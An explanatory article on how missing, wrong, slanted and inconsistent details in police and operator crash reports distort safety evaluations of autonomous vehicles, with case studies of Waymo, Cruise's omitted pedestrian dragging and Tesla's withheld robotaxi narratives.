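# Biased and incomplete accident narratives as data: how reporting errors affect safety evaluation of autonomous vehicles

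## What is a crash narrative, and how is it used to judge autonomous vehicles?

A crash narrative is the free-text account of a road crash in a report by a police officer or a company. The report also has structured fields, which the author fills in from fixed lists of codes for things like weather, injury severity and point of impact. Regulators and researchers use both to judge automated driving systems (ADS), which do all of the driving within set limits, as in a robotaxi. With driver assistance, or "Level 2" automation, by contrast, a person must supervise throughout. In the United States, the main public files on ADS crashes consist of reports by manufacturers or by operators, the companies that run the vehicles.

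One such report concerns a November 2025 crash in Los Angeles. The robotaxi operator Waymo filed it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, under a rule called the Standing General Order (SGO). A copy appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025). Waymo wrote that its car was heading northwest shortly after noon when it approached a passenger car slowly leaving a driveway, ahead and to the right. As the Waymo passed, the other car moved forward into the road and its front touched the Waymo's right side. The ADS was driving, and the Waymo was damaged. The rest of the account is legal boilerplate.

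The narrative gives the order of events and who moved into whom. It leaves out how fast either vehicle was going, how far apart they were when the other car started forward, and whether the Waymo braked or steered away. It also omits what each party could see, which would matter a good deal if a hedge or a parked van stood beside the driveway. Waymo did report its own car's speed, 22 mph, but in a structured field, so anyone who reads only the text will miss it. The other driver's version is absent, and the field for an investigating agency contains "N/A". Waymo's account may be perfectly accurate, but an analyst can't tell from it whether a careful human driver would have slowed down for that driveway.

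### From the road to the database

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), the key to the public files for the form in use until June 2025, lists 137 columns. The narrative is one of them, with room for 4,000 characters, while weather takes up nine. For each vehicle's movement before the crash, the company picks a code such as "Proceeding Straight" or "Backing", or "Other, see Narrative" if nothing fits. Other columns show how the company first learned of the crash and what other evidence exists, such as video or data from an event data recorder (a device in the car that stores speed, braking and similar data for the seconds around a crash). The public files indicate whether a video exists but do not include it.

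Many forms also have a diagram. Police officers commonly sketch the scene, with arrows for the vehicles' paths. California's form for autonomous vehicles has a simpler drawing that marks damage to the vehicle, followed by the narrative on the second page and the checkboxes on the third. *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 970 copies of this form. NHTSA's public files have columns for contact areas, such as front right, instead of a drawing.

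A crash in Santa Monica, California, shows how an event becomes a record. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school. People at the scene saw the crash, and the car's sensors recorded it. Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that it had contacted NHTSA the same day, and according to NHTSA (2026), the company filed the required report five days later. Waymo also said publicly, as TechSpot reported, that the child had come out from behind a tall SUV and that the car had braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before contact. An operator can evidently hold the kind of detail that the Los Angeles narrative lacks, and someone at the company decides for each crash how much of that detail to include in the narrative.

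NHTSA then removes personal information, such as street names and exact dates, along with anything the company claims as confidential business information, and publishes the rest. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found redactions in nearly all the narratives they read, and a few had no text left. The last step is extraction, in which an analyst, a set of rules or a language model converts the remaining text into coded values.

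Facts can be lost or distorted at every stage of reporting. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report information even if they haven't verified it, and doesn't require them to look for more. California's collision files also include a report of an event that may not have been a collision. In that July 2024 report, Waymo (2024) described a cyclist who put out a hand, touched a stationary Waymo car, backed up slightly, dropped the bicycle and fell. The company wrote that it was unclear whether the car and the bicycle had touched, and that it was filing partly because a media report alleged a crash.

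Accounts also change after filing. Waymo revised its narrative of a November 2024 crash in Tempe, Arizona, to clarify what its car had done beforehand, according to another *NHTSA SGO crash report* on Platform Aeronaut's site. So anyone who works with these data has to distinguish between what happened on the road, what the author wrote, and what a program or analyst later extracted from the text.

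### Who writes the reports, and which crashes qualify

Police reports cover ordinary human driving. An officer usually arrives after the crash and relies on drivers, bystanders and physical traces. Researchers have measured the resulting error rates. The property damage threshold for a report varies by state. Teoh and colleagues put it at $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Crashes on private property, such as parking lots, typically do not count as reportable.

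The Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) is NHTSA's census of fatal crashes. It includes any crash that involves a motor vehicle on a road open to the public and kills someone within 30 days. According to NHTSA, trained state employees code each case from existing documents, including the police report and the state's license, registration, highway and vital statistics files. A mistake by the officer at the scene can therefore enter the census unless another file contradicts it.

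The Crash Report Sampling System (CRSS), which shares an NHTSA coding manual with FARS, is a national sample of police-reported crashes of all severities. Analysts cannot narrow the sample to a single state or city, so it is hard to use for comparing robotaxis in Phoenix with human drivers there. Teoh and colleagues used state police databases instead.

In-depth investigations take longer and provide much more detail. Trained investigators examine the vehicles and the scene, and download recorder data where they can, before writing their account. Agencies choose these crashes by sampling, or because they are severe or novel. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, federal investigators pointed to the car's perception, its human supervision, and weak risk assessment inside the company, which no checkbox on a crash form would have captured.

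The SGO files contain the reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 from a named list of manufacturers, developers and operators. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 16, 2025, covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The company has five days to report if:

- someone died or went to a hospital for treatment;
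- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user;
- an air bag deployed;
- a vehicle needed towing (ADS crashes only).

Companies must include other ADS crashes in a monthly report if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they must report a crash only if their vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object. For example, a company must report that its robotaxi scraped a parked car even if the repair is cheap, but it may not have to report that another driver tapped its robotaxi at a red light. Level 2 crashes have no monthly category. Earlier versions of the order covered almost any physical contact, so raw counts from 2024 and 2026 are not directly comparable. Companies also do not have to report mileage, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the reports alone.

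California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has had its own crash-reporting system for autonomous test vehicles since 2014. Manufacturers must report, within ten days, any collision on a public road that causes injury, death or property damage of any amount, and a company representative certifies the form under penalty of perjury. Of the 970 reports that Alam and colleagues downloaded in April 2026, 424 were under the name Waymo LLC. A single crash in San Francisco can lead to a DMV report, a federal Standing General Order (SGO) report and a police report, each with its own rules.

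### Two uses of crash reports

The first use of crash narratives is to build simulated tests. Logs of everyday driving contain very few crashes, and staging crashes on public streets is unsafe. In scenario reconstruction, a person or a program turns a crash report into a simulation with a road layout, vehicles, starting positions, speeds and paths. A scenario benchmark is a fixed set of simulated situations that developers can use to test and compare driving systems.

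A simulation needs a number for every speed and position, but crash reports seldom supply them, so the reconstruction software or its user has to fill in the rest. Alam and colleagues used a language model to extract these details from the California reports. It returned no speed for the autonomous vehicle in 76% of them and none for the other party in 88%. Lane positions were missing for each in more than three quarters. Some of the missing details may have been in the reports, since the researchers had told the model to give no answer when it was less than 50% confident. Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAVeD* that text reports in general contain too little about sequence and timing for reconstruction, though they had some reason to stress this because they were presenting a rival collection of videos. Patrikar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Negative Data*,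 call it unclear whether simulations built from NHTSA's reports are realistic enough to support a safety claim.

The second use is to help decide which crashes to count, and how to classify them, when comparing an ADS with a human baseline, meaning the crash record of human drivers. Teoh and colleagues began with 977 distinct crashes from the SGO files for July 2021 to December 2024. From the narratives they coded whether the automation was driving, what type of crash it was, and whether the automated vehicle was the main contributor. They also judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Without that filter the comparison would be unfair to robotaxis, because their operators had to report minor crashes that human drivers would not report to the police.

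After exclusions, 736 crashes remained, of which the coders thought 22% were possibly reportable. Waymo cars with no human driver on board had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Most of the judgments behind the 64 rest on sentences that Waymo wrote, and the researchers complain that a phrase like "sustained minor damage" can mean many things. The mileage also came from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily.

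### Four defects

Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard from 30 mph for a drifting plastic bag, and a van runs into the back of it while it is still rolling. The operator's report could be defective in four ways:

- Missing, where a fact is absent: "A van made contact with the rear of the AV."
- Wrong, where a fact is false: "The AV had been stationary for ten seconds when the van hit it."
- Slanted, where the author selects or words the facts to favor one party: "The AV slowed for an object in the road, but the van driver failed to keep a safe distance."
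- Inconsistent, where two parts of the record disagree: the narrative has the AV "slowing", and the box for its movement contains "Stopped".

The categories overlap a little. Leaving out the hard braking creates a gap, and it is also a slant if the author left it out because it looked bad. The categories differ more in how easy they are to notice. A reader can see a blank or a contradiction in the record itself, but cannot tell from the contradiction alone which entry is false. A wrong or slanted account can read smoothly and agree with every checkbox, and then it takes video, recorder data or another witness to expose it.

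Contradictions in real crash reports are often mundane. In a June 2026 report, copied in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* (2026), the narrative places the collision in "Scottsdale, California", under a heading that gives Arizona. A program that sorts crashes by state might not correct this error as easily as a person would.

Analysts can also introduce errors when they extract data from an accurate report. In a December 2024 narrative, Waymo (2024) wrote that a test driver had switched to manual mode immediately before an oncoming SUV hit the car, and that the ADS was not engaged at the time of impact. Both statements can be true, but an analyst who uses only the second will classify the crash as human driving, whereas Teoh and colleagues count a last-moment takeover to avoid a collision as automated operation. Alam and colleagues had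 the same difficulty on a larger scale. Their checks flagged 71% of the California reports for inconsistent vehicle movements, which they attributed to a mixture of mismatches between fields and text, limits of their own parser, and real ambiguity. The 71% therefore does not measure how often the reports contradict themselves.

Unreported crashes are a separate problem from all four, because they leave no record to compare with other evidence. Teoh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of US crashes in 2019, including about a third of those with injuries, were not reported to the police. Companies miss crashes too. The maker of a Level 2 car may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with better telemetry can therefore show more crashes simply because it knows about more of them.

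A model that consults crash narratives can also mistake gaps in the collection for evidence of safety. Patrikar and colleagues let a vision-language model, which takes images and text, consult crash narratives and ordinary driving records when judging proposed driving actions. The model became much better at recognizing reasonable actions, but it caught only 50% of unsafe ones, down from 72%. Many of the errors arose where the researchers' small collection held no similar crash, and they suspect that the model treated the absence as a weak sign that the action was safe.

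## How accurate are police crash reports?

Police reports are usually right about where and when a crash happened and how many vehicles it involved. They are much less reliable about how fast people were driving, what they could see and how badly they were hurt. Anyone who wants to simulate the crash or judge the driver needs those details most.

### How an officer pieces a crash together

Suppose a car hits a cyclist at an intersection at dusk. By the time an officer arrives, an ambulance may have left with the cyclist, and the driver may have moved the car to the curb. The officer talks to the driver and any bystanders who stayed, looks at the dents, debris and any tire marks, and writes down a sequence of events that fits the evidence. The officer then fills in a form, perhaps back at the station.

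Witnesses remember crashes poorly. Shinar and Treat (1977), in *Tri-Level Study*, cite experiments by Loftus and Palmer (1974) in which the wording of a question changed how fast people remembered the cars going. They also warn that hindsight affects investigators, who already know the outcome when they start looking for the cause. Drivers also have reasons to distort their accounts, since the officer can ticket them and an insurer may read the report.

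If one party is dead or in the hospital, the other's account may go unchallenged. A driver who says a pedestrian "came out of nowhere" may be giving an honest impression or hiding that they were looking at a phone. This happens mostly to people outside cars. In Michigan in 2022, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were only 1.2% of the people in crashes but 25.1% of those whom police recorded as killed or seriously injured, according to Bowman, Flannagan and colleagues (2024) in *GDPR-anonymous population overlap estimation*. Police also never hear about many of these crashes. *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* (2024) estimates that NHTSA's data undercounts injured pedestrians by about 16% and injured cyclists by about 37%.

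The report form also causes errors. Some officers in Indiana entered snow under "weather" because it was on the road, even though none was falling.

### The Indiana comparison

That example comes from *The Validity of Police Reported Accident Data* (Shinar, Treat and McDonald, 1983), an unusually thorough check on police data. The study took a random sample of 124 crashes, involving 207 drivers, in Monroe County, Indiana, from 1971 to 1975. Both the police and a team of specialists had investigated each crash. An automotive engineer examined the vehicles, a psychologist interviewed the drivers and a reconstruction specialist studied the road. The team spent about 40 working hours on a crash and followed up injuries for as long as a month. It worked separately from the legal system, so drivers could admit things they would not tell an officer. The study treats the team's findings as the truth.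 Some must have been wrong, but they are probably about as close to the truth as anyone has come for an ordinary sample of crashes.

The obvious way to compare the two sources is to count how often they agree, but this breaks down for anything rare. The team blamed fatigue for two drivers and the police blamed it for one, a different driver. The police had therefore failed completely, and yet the sources "agreed" 98.6% of the time, because fatigue was absent from nearly every file. Shinar and colleagues therefore used a measure from information theory, the uncertainty coefficient:

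UC = (U(Y) − U(Y|X)) / U(Y)

Y is the team's finding and X is the police entry. U(Y) measures how unsure a reader would be about the team's finding before seeing the police report. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of cases in each category. U(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains after the reader sees the report. A coefficient of 1 means that the police entry fully determines the team's finding, and 0 means that it gives no information about it. For failure to yield the right of way, the police entry reduced the uncertainty from 0.634 to 0.184, for a coefficient of about 0.71. For fatigue, the coefficient was 0.001.

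Shinar and Treat's figures for the basic facts of the crash were as follows:

| Police entry | Agreement with the team | Uncertainty coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 99.2% | 0.99 |
| Number of vehicles or other parties | 98.4% | 0.90 |
| Day of the week | 93.5% | 0.88 |
| Paths on which the vehicles met | 88.7% | 0.80 |
| Light | 94.4% | 0.78 |
| Weather | 93.5% | 0.72 |
| Road dry, wet or snowy | 94.4% | 0.71 |
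| Road straight or curved | 89.5% | 0.68 |
| Speed limit | 60.5% | 0.59 |
| Road surface material | 88.7% | 0.37 |
| Severity of the crash | 69.4% | 0.25 |
| Road level or sloping | 58.9% | 0.17 |

Location was also among the most reliable entries. Surface material and vehicle paths had the same rate of agreement but very different coefficients, presumably because one surface was so common that an officer who always recorded it would have had nearly the same rate of agreement.

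The errors about severity are the most worrying in the table. In 38 of the 124 crashes, the police recorded only property damage when somebody had been hurt, and they never recorded an injury when nobody had been. Officers file their reports soon after the crash, before some injuries come to light. The police also recorded 22 crashes on slopes as being on level ground, and 14 crashes on level ground as being on slopes. The team counted any grade below 2% as level, a threshold that is hard to judge by eye.

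The police gave the wrong speed limit in 28 crashes and left it blank in another 21. The coefficient of 0.59 ignores the blanks, so it slightly overstates the reports' accuracy. Accuracy varied widely by agency. The county police got the limit right in 6 of 28 reports, compared with 56 of 61 for the city police, and the state police made one mistake.

### What officers blame, and what they miss

Officers were best at spotting plain violations. They blamed a failure to yield 40 times, and the team agreed with 32 of those and found only one case that officers had missed. Officers also identified 80% of the cases in which a driver had run a stop sign, but only 56% of those involving excessive speed. Part of that gap may exist because the team meant "too fast for the conditions" and the police meant "over the limit". Officers never correctly identified fatigue or inexperience.

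The police caught about 3% of the cases in which the team thought that something blocking a driver's view had helped cause the crash, and missed the other 30. Shinar and colleagues suggest that officers habitually skipped the environmental part of the form. They also note that part of an officer's job is to decide who was legally at fault, and an object such as a hedge can't be. In a simulation built from a report that omits the obstruction, an autonomous vehicle would have a clear view that the original driver didn't have.

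Averaged over all the causes, the police identified 48% of what the team found, with a false alarm rate of 3%. A cause that an officer names therefore deserves some weight, but leaving a cause out of the report is little evidence that it played no part. The averages are rough because some causes were rare in the sample. Drinking, for example, was a cause in only three crashes.

### NHTSA's comparison and the injury codes

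In *Police Accident Report (PAR) Quality Assessment Project*, a study for NHTSA, Greenberg (1996) compared police reports on 939 crashes in 1991, from four parts of the country, with the files of the agency's own in-depth investigators. He counted a discrepancy whenever the two disagreed or the police had left out something the investigators knew.

The month and the number of vehicles never differed. The make of the vehicle and the occupants' seats differed in at most about 2% of cases. Discrepancies were most common in the manner of collision (12% to 28% of cases, depending on the area) and the use of seat belts and other restraints (12% to 37%).

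Some of these errors came from the forms. In one suburban county in the South, 40 of the 58 disagreements about the manner of collision involved single-car crashes that the police had labeled as "head-on", "rear end" or similar. Without those cases, the county's discrepancy rate falls from 27.5% to 8.8%. A program that reads only the label might add a second car to the simulation, though a person reading the whole report would see the mistake at once. A county in the Northeast had the highest discrepancy rate for speed limits, at 8.6%. Its form listed the limit for each road instead of each vehicle, so the reader had to work out from the diagram which vehicle was on which road.

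The in-depth files were sometimes wrong too. One listed a passenger named Thelma as male, while the police report listed her as female. The investigators also used the police report as a source, so any error they copied from it would count as agreement. The sample included only crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed. A car that hits a pedestrian or cyclist can often drive away, so Greenberg's figures are a poor guide to the crashes in which the officer is most likely to hear only one side's account.

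Greenberg found fairly few discrepancies in injury codes (0% to 13%), but he accepted any two codes that were consistent with each other. *Reliability of Police-Reported Information for Determining Crash and Injury Severity* (Farmer, 2003) used a stricter test, comparing police codes with the medical scale that NHTSA's investigators use. Of the drivers whom police had coded as having "incapacitating" injuries, 49% had no more than minor injuries. The share was higher for women (53%) than for men (44%), and higher for younger drivers (50%) than for elderly ones (37%).

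Police understated injuries in Indiana and overstated them here. Both findings can be true, because an officer can miss an injury that appears the next day and can also overestimate the injuries of someone who is bleeding and frightened. So the errors won't necessarily cancel out in a count of serious injuries, and they will affect some groups of people more than others.

Farmer also tested the speed limit as a proxy for crash severity. Of the vehicles that crashed on roads with a limit of 60 mph or more, 79% changed velocity by less than 25 mph in the crash. Their travel speeds may have been much higher, since a driver may brake before impact or the collision may be glancing. But if a report gives no speed and a test builder starts both cars at the speed limit, the simulated crash may well be much more severe than the real one.

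### Two crashes in Texas

On the evening of April 17, 2021, a Tesla Model S ran off a residential street in Spring, near Houston, hit a tree and caught fire. Both men in it died. Deputies found one in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. Constable Mark Herman told a television station that his deputies felt "very confident just with the positioning of the bodies" that nobody had been driving, according to Fortune's *In fatal Tesla crash, ‘no one’ was driving, investigators say* (2021).

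The deputies correctly reported where the bodies were but wrongly concluded that no one had been driving. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, examined the steering wheel and the event data recorder. Six months after the crash, NTSB (2021) announced that both front seats had been occupied and that an impact had damaged the wheel. *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved* (Krisher, 2023) describes the agency's final report, which found that the driver's belt had been fastened, that the accelerator had moved as it would under a person's foot, and that a security camera at his home had filmed the two men getting into the front. He most likely climbed into the back after the crash. NTSB blamed speed, alcohol and sedating antihistamines, and concluded that Tesla's Autopilot could not have been in use because the street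 had no lane lines.

A formal crash report might have been more careful than the constable's remarks to reporters, but an analyst who relied on those remarks would have classified a drunk-driving crash as one in which a car with driver assistance was left to drive itself. Correcting the error took luck as well as skill, because the fire had destroyed the car's main data storage and damaged the module that records speed and seat belt use.

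In the other case, the misleading account came from the driver. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran straight through a T-junction in Katy, another Houston suburb, and into a house, where it killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that he had been using Full Self-Driving, which is a Level 2 system despite its name. The sheriff's office repeated this claim in a statement and attributed it to the driver, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). Tesla's head of AI replied online that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

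The driver and Tesla both had an interest in the answer, and data recovered from the car supported Tesla's claim of an override. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged the system but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going faster than 70 mph when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit. The driver's account was therefore true, but it left out the override, which was the most important fact. If an officer had recorded that account in a yes-or-no box for "automation engaged", the answer would have been "yes", and most readers would have blamed the software.

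The data do not show why the pedal was pressed. The driver told investigators that he had "passed out" and that his last memory was of a highway, according to ABC11's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). Doctors found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack. Investigators say he never touched the brake and have accused him of overriding the system, but a pedal sensor can't distinguish a deliberate push from the pressure of an unconscious man's foot. The NTSB's final report, which is to give the probable cause, may not appear until 2028.

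In both cases, federal investigators got involved within days because a fatal Tesla crash had made headlines. They don't investigate ordinary collisions at intersections, so the first account of those crashes usually goes uncorrected.

### What a test builder can use

Police reports are reliable for the location, date and number of vehicles. The broad collision type, such as right-angle or rear-end, is usable if the narrative and diagram match the coded entry. Light and weather entries are fairly reliable and easy to check against sunset times and weather records.

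Maps and the road authority's records are better sources than police reports for speed limits, curves, slopes and road surfaces. Since the reported location is usually right, a test builder can use it to look these up, as long as nobody has rebuilt the road since the crash. This takes little work and avoids relying on several of the least accurate entries in the Indiana table.

A map won't show how fast the cars were going, whether a parked van blocked the view, or whether the driver was tired or looking at a phone. Without a recording or other physical evidence, a test builder should treat these details as unknown, even if the narrative states them as fact. They should also treat the force of the collision as unknown rather than infer it from the severity of the injuries.

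The exact error rates from these studies should not be applied to present-day reports. Shinar and Treat warned against extending their results beyond the three agencies in one Indiana county, and Greenberg found large differences between areas in the same year. Report forms have also changed. Bowman and colleagues list Michigan's injury codes as "possible", "suspected minor" and "suspected serious", so Farmer's 49% figure for "incapacitating" injuries has no exact modern equivalent.

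The ranking of variables by accuracy has probably held up better than the specific figures. Dates and vehicle counts ranked high in both the 1970s and 1991, and the reasons for the less accurate entries still apply: the officer did not see the crash, has limited time, and has to think about who broke the law. Bowman and colleagues still describe many parts of Michigan's reports as very reliable but single out injury severity as subjective.

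Recent research tends to cover one variable or one group of people at a time, and gaps remain. According to Carrier Management (2024), researchers who compared child passengers' injuries in crash reports with those in hospital records said nobody had done so before. For pedestrians and cyclists, there is much better evidence on how many injuries the police never record than on whether the reports they do write describe the crash correctly.

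## What do companies leave out when they report their own vehicles' crashes?

A robotaxi operator can usually find out what happened in a crash more easily than a police officer can, because its car carries cameras and other sensors. Its engineers can often watch the recording within hours. If the operator's report omits a fact, there is a good chance that someone at the company knew it or could have looked it up. The two best-documented cases are Cruise, which filed a false report in 2023, and Tesla, which kept all of its robotaxi narratives out of public view until May 2026.

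### What NHTSA asks for

The Standing General Order now names 106 companies and defines a crash broadly. If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide, the operator may have to report the crash even though nothing touched the robotaxi. The time limit for reporting starts when the company hears of a crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it wanted to leave companies few judgment calls about what counts.

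The June 2025 amendment reduced the follow-up required of companies. Previously, a company had to report the most serious crashes within one day and file an update on the tenth day, even if it had learned nothing new. Now it has five days to report and must file an update only if it receives "materially new or materially different information" about one of nine items, including the narrative, the injuries and whether the automation was engaged. The update is due by the 15th of the following month. NHTSA requires no updates for the less serious crashes that companies report monthly, although it asks companies to tell it about errors they discover in any report.

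A company can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the name of the automation version, whether the vehicle was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. In the narrative, the company has to bracket the specific words it wants withheld and send a separate request with its reasons. NHTSA says these claims should be "narrowly tailored", but it keeps the bracketed words out of the public file until its chief counsel rules on the request, so even a weak claim keeps them out until then. The redaction label in the file shows only that the company asked for confidentiality.

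NHTSA also tells companies to use the narrative for any relevant detail that has no separate field. The narrative is therefore the field with the most explanation, and it is one of the few that companies can withhold.

In May 2026, after reading 14 public comments, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged and said it planned to turn the order into a regulation. Some commenters had asked for independent verification of the reports, but NHTSA refused, partly because checking the reports would delay them. It said it can investigate a crash itself and already looks at police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. It called the order "an early-warning mechanism" and said it had not designed the order for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies.

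NHTSA warns on its data page that companies have sometimes labeled Level 2 systems as ADS, and ADS as Level 2. It also warns that one crash can appear several times, and that the identifier meant to link the copies may be wrong or missing if the company reported an incorrect vehicle identification number. Apart from redactions and a few fields that NHTSA generates, the files reproduce what the companies submitted.

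### The operator's conflict of interest

The operator has the best evidence about a crash, and it also writes the report on which it is judged. NHTSA uses these reports to decide which companies to investigate, and an investigation can end in a recall. A police officer may also misjudge a crash, but has less reason to favor the company, which could lose its license if its robotaxi was at fault.

A report also involves little investigation. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours of staff time: one hour from an engineer and 20 minutes each from an engineering manager, a lawyer and an information manager. The specialists in the Indiana study spent about 20 times as long on each crash.

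Operators also have reasons to report honestly. NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. It can ask for the video, and other people may have seen or filmed the crash. An accurate account also often favors the operator, since human drivers frequently run into stationary robotaxis. But these checks are strongest for serious crashes in busy places. If a robotaxi scrapes a pole in an empty alley, the operator's report may be the only account. It is also harder to prove that a report is selective than that it is false.

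### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its system didn't detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024).

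More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later pieced together what they did with that knowledge, using internal messages and interviews with 88 people, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The events of October 3 ran as follows:

- **Morning:** Cruise employees briefed NHTSA by video call and did not mention the dragging. They had planned to let the video show it, but the connection was poor, and the presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it.
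- **10:59 a.m.:** As the call was ending, an NHTSA employee emailed Cruise to ask for the video.
- **11:30 a.m.:** A Cruise paralegal circulated a draft of the one-day report that NHTSA then required.
- **1:40 p.m.:** Cruise sent NHTSA the full video, including the dragging.
- **2:37 p.m.:** Cruise filed the report. The narrative left out the dragging.

NHTSA had a video of the dragging 57 minutes before Cruise filed a report that didn't mention the dragging, so it is hard to argue that Cruise was trying to hide the event from the agency indefinitely. But people who relied on the public file couldn't learn about the dragging from it, because it doesn't include videos.

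The omission remained after review. Company policy required a deputy general counsel and the communications director to approve the narrative, and the deputy general counsel had discussed the dragging before the call with NHTSA. The reviewers changed the description of the Nissan "launching" the pedestrian in front of the Cruise car to "deflecting" her, but nobody asked whether to add what the Cruise car did next. The paralegal said he hadn't known about the dragging.

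He was also responsible for the ten-day update. He asked three colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, and in particular about the pedestrian. One of them replied that there wasn't, meaning her medical condition. The paralegal took this as an answer to both questions, checked the company's incident database and filed the old narrative again, with a statement that there were "no updates". No lawyer appears to have read it. (Quinn Emanuel dates this report to October 10, and NHTSA's *Consent Order* of 2024 dates it to October 11.)

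Cruise learned on October 12 that NHTSA intended to investigate. For a meeting the next day, its staff prepared talking points that called such investigations "punitive" and "reputationally harmful". At the meeting, the NHTSA official said that the agency had found out about the dragging only by watching the video. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. Cruise did not file a report that included the dragging until November 3. General Motors had pressed for the report, but a Cruise lawyer doubted it was needed because a forthcoming recall report would cover the dragging. The new sentence accurately said that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary", but it did not make clear that a woman was trapped under the car.

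The form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but some Cruise employees told the law firm Quinn Emanuel that they thought the narrative only had to describe the collision. An internal draft contained a similar argument, that the purpose of a report was to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred. NHTSA's references to early warning give this narrower reading some support, but Quinn Emanuel rejected it.

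It is less clear whether Cruise meant to deceive. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, as reported in ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) noted that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits General Motors' own. Ten months later, Cruise signed a deferred prosecution agreement in which it accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Under such an agreement, the government can drop the case if the company complies, so no court tested the evidence of intent. Cruise's admission still deserves more weight than a finding by its own lawyers.

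Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under that agreement and a $1.5 million civil penalty to NHTSA. Losing its business probably harmed the company more than these penalties did. It stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Fortune (2024).

The public data appears to have kept the false narrative after Cruise corrected it. According to the release log in the key to the files, the file that NHTSA published on November 15, 2023 covered reports received through October 16. It should therefore have contained both defective versions but not the corrected one, which Cruise filed 12 days before the file was published. The archive can hold several versions of a report, and an analyst who keeps the earliest because memories were fresher then would keep the wrong one in this case.

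California's collision files may not help either. Cruise held that the state's form applied only to cars on a testing permit, and this car had a deployment permit. If Cruise was right, it didn't have to give the state a narrative of the most severe crash in its history.

The settlement also revealed some lesser-known omissions. Cruise reviewed its earlier reports to NHTSA and amended four to add details about what the ADS had done. All four were low-speed crashes without severe injuries, and probably no one would have reopened the reports if Cruise hadn't already been in trouble. Because Cruise reviewed its own reports, there may be others with similar omissions.

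### Tesla's 17 withheld narratives

Tesla's reports on its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, start with crashes in July 2025. For most of a year, the public could see the reports' structured fields, but the same redaction label replaced every narrative. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* (2026) describes Tesla as the only ADS operator that withheld its narratives, while Waymo, Zoox and others published detailed accounts.

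Electrek reports that Tesla said it would "suffer financial harm" if the narratives were public, because competitors could use them to judge its progress. The concern has some merit, since a series of narratives can reveal where a system gets stuck and how often employees have to rescue it. But Tesla's competitors were publishing the same kind of information about themselves, and an account of a city bus sideswiping a stationary car seems unlikely to contain a trade secret. Withholding the whole text every time also fits badly with NHTSA's instruction to bracket specific words. Still, unlike Cruise, Tesla withheld the text from the public rather than from the agency, using a procedure that NHTSA provides.

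In May 2026, Tesla refiled its crash reports without the confidentiality claims. They covered 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, all with a safety monitor (an employee who watches over the automated driving system, or ADS) in the car. In six of them, the Tesla was stationary when something hit it. Four of these were hit from behind, one had its mirror clipped by a pedicab, and one was sideswiped by a bus. In three more crashes, a car, an SUV or a dog ran into a moving Tesla. In another two, a teleoperator was driving. In the remaining six, the Tesla touched something stationary, such as a pole or a parked tow truck, while the ADS was driving. In one of these six, the car already had a punctured tire when it touched a curb.

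Taken at face value, Tesla's accounts support Electrek's conclusion that the automated system was not to blame for most of the crashes. Here is how some of them look with and without the narrative:

| Date | Structured fields | Added by the narrative |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Fixed object, 8 mph, minor injury | The ADS would not proceed, and a teleoperator drove over a curb into a metal fence |
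| July 2025 | SUV, 2 mph, minor injury with hospitalization | The Tesla was creeping forward at a yield sign when an SUV hit it from behind |
| September 2025 | Cyclist, 0 mph, property damage | A passing pedicab clipped the mirror of the stopped Tesla |
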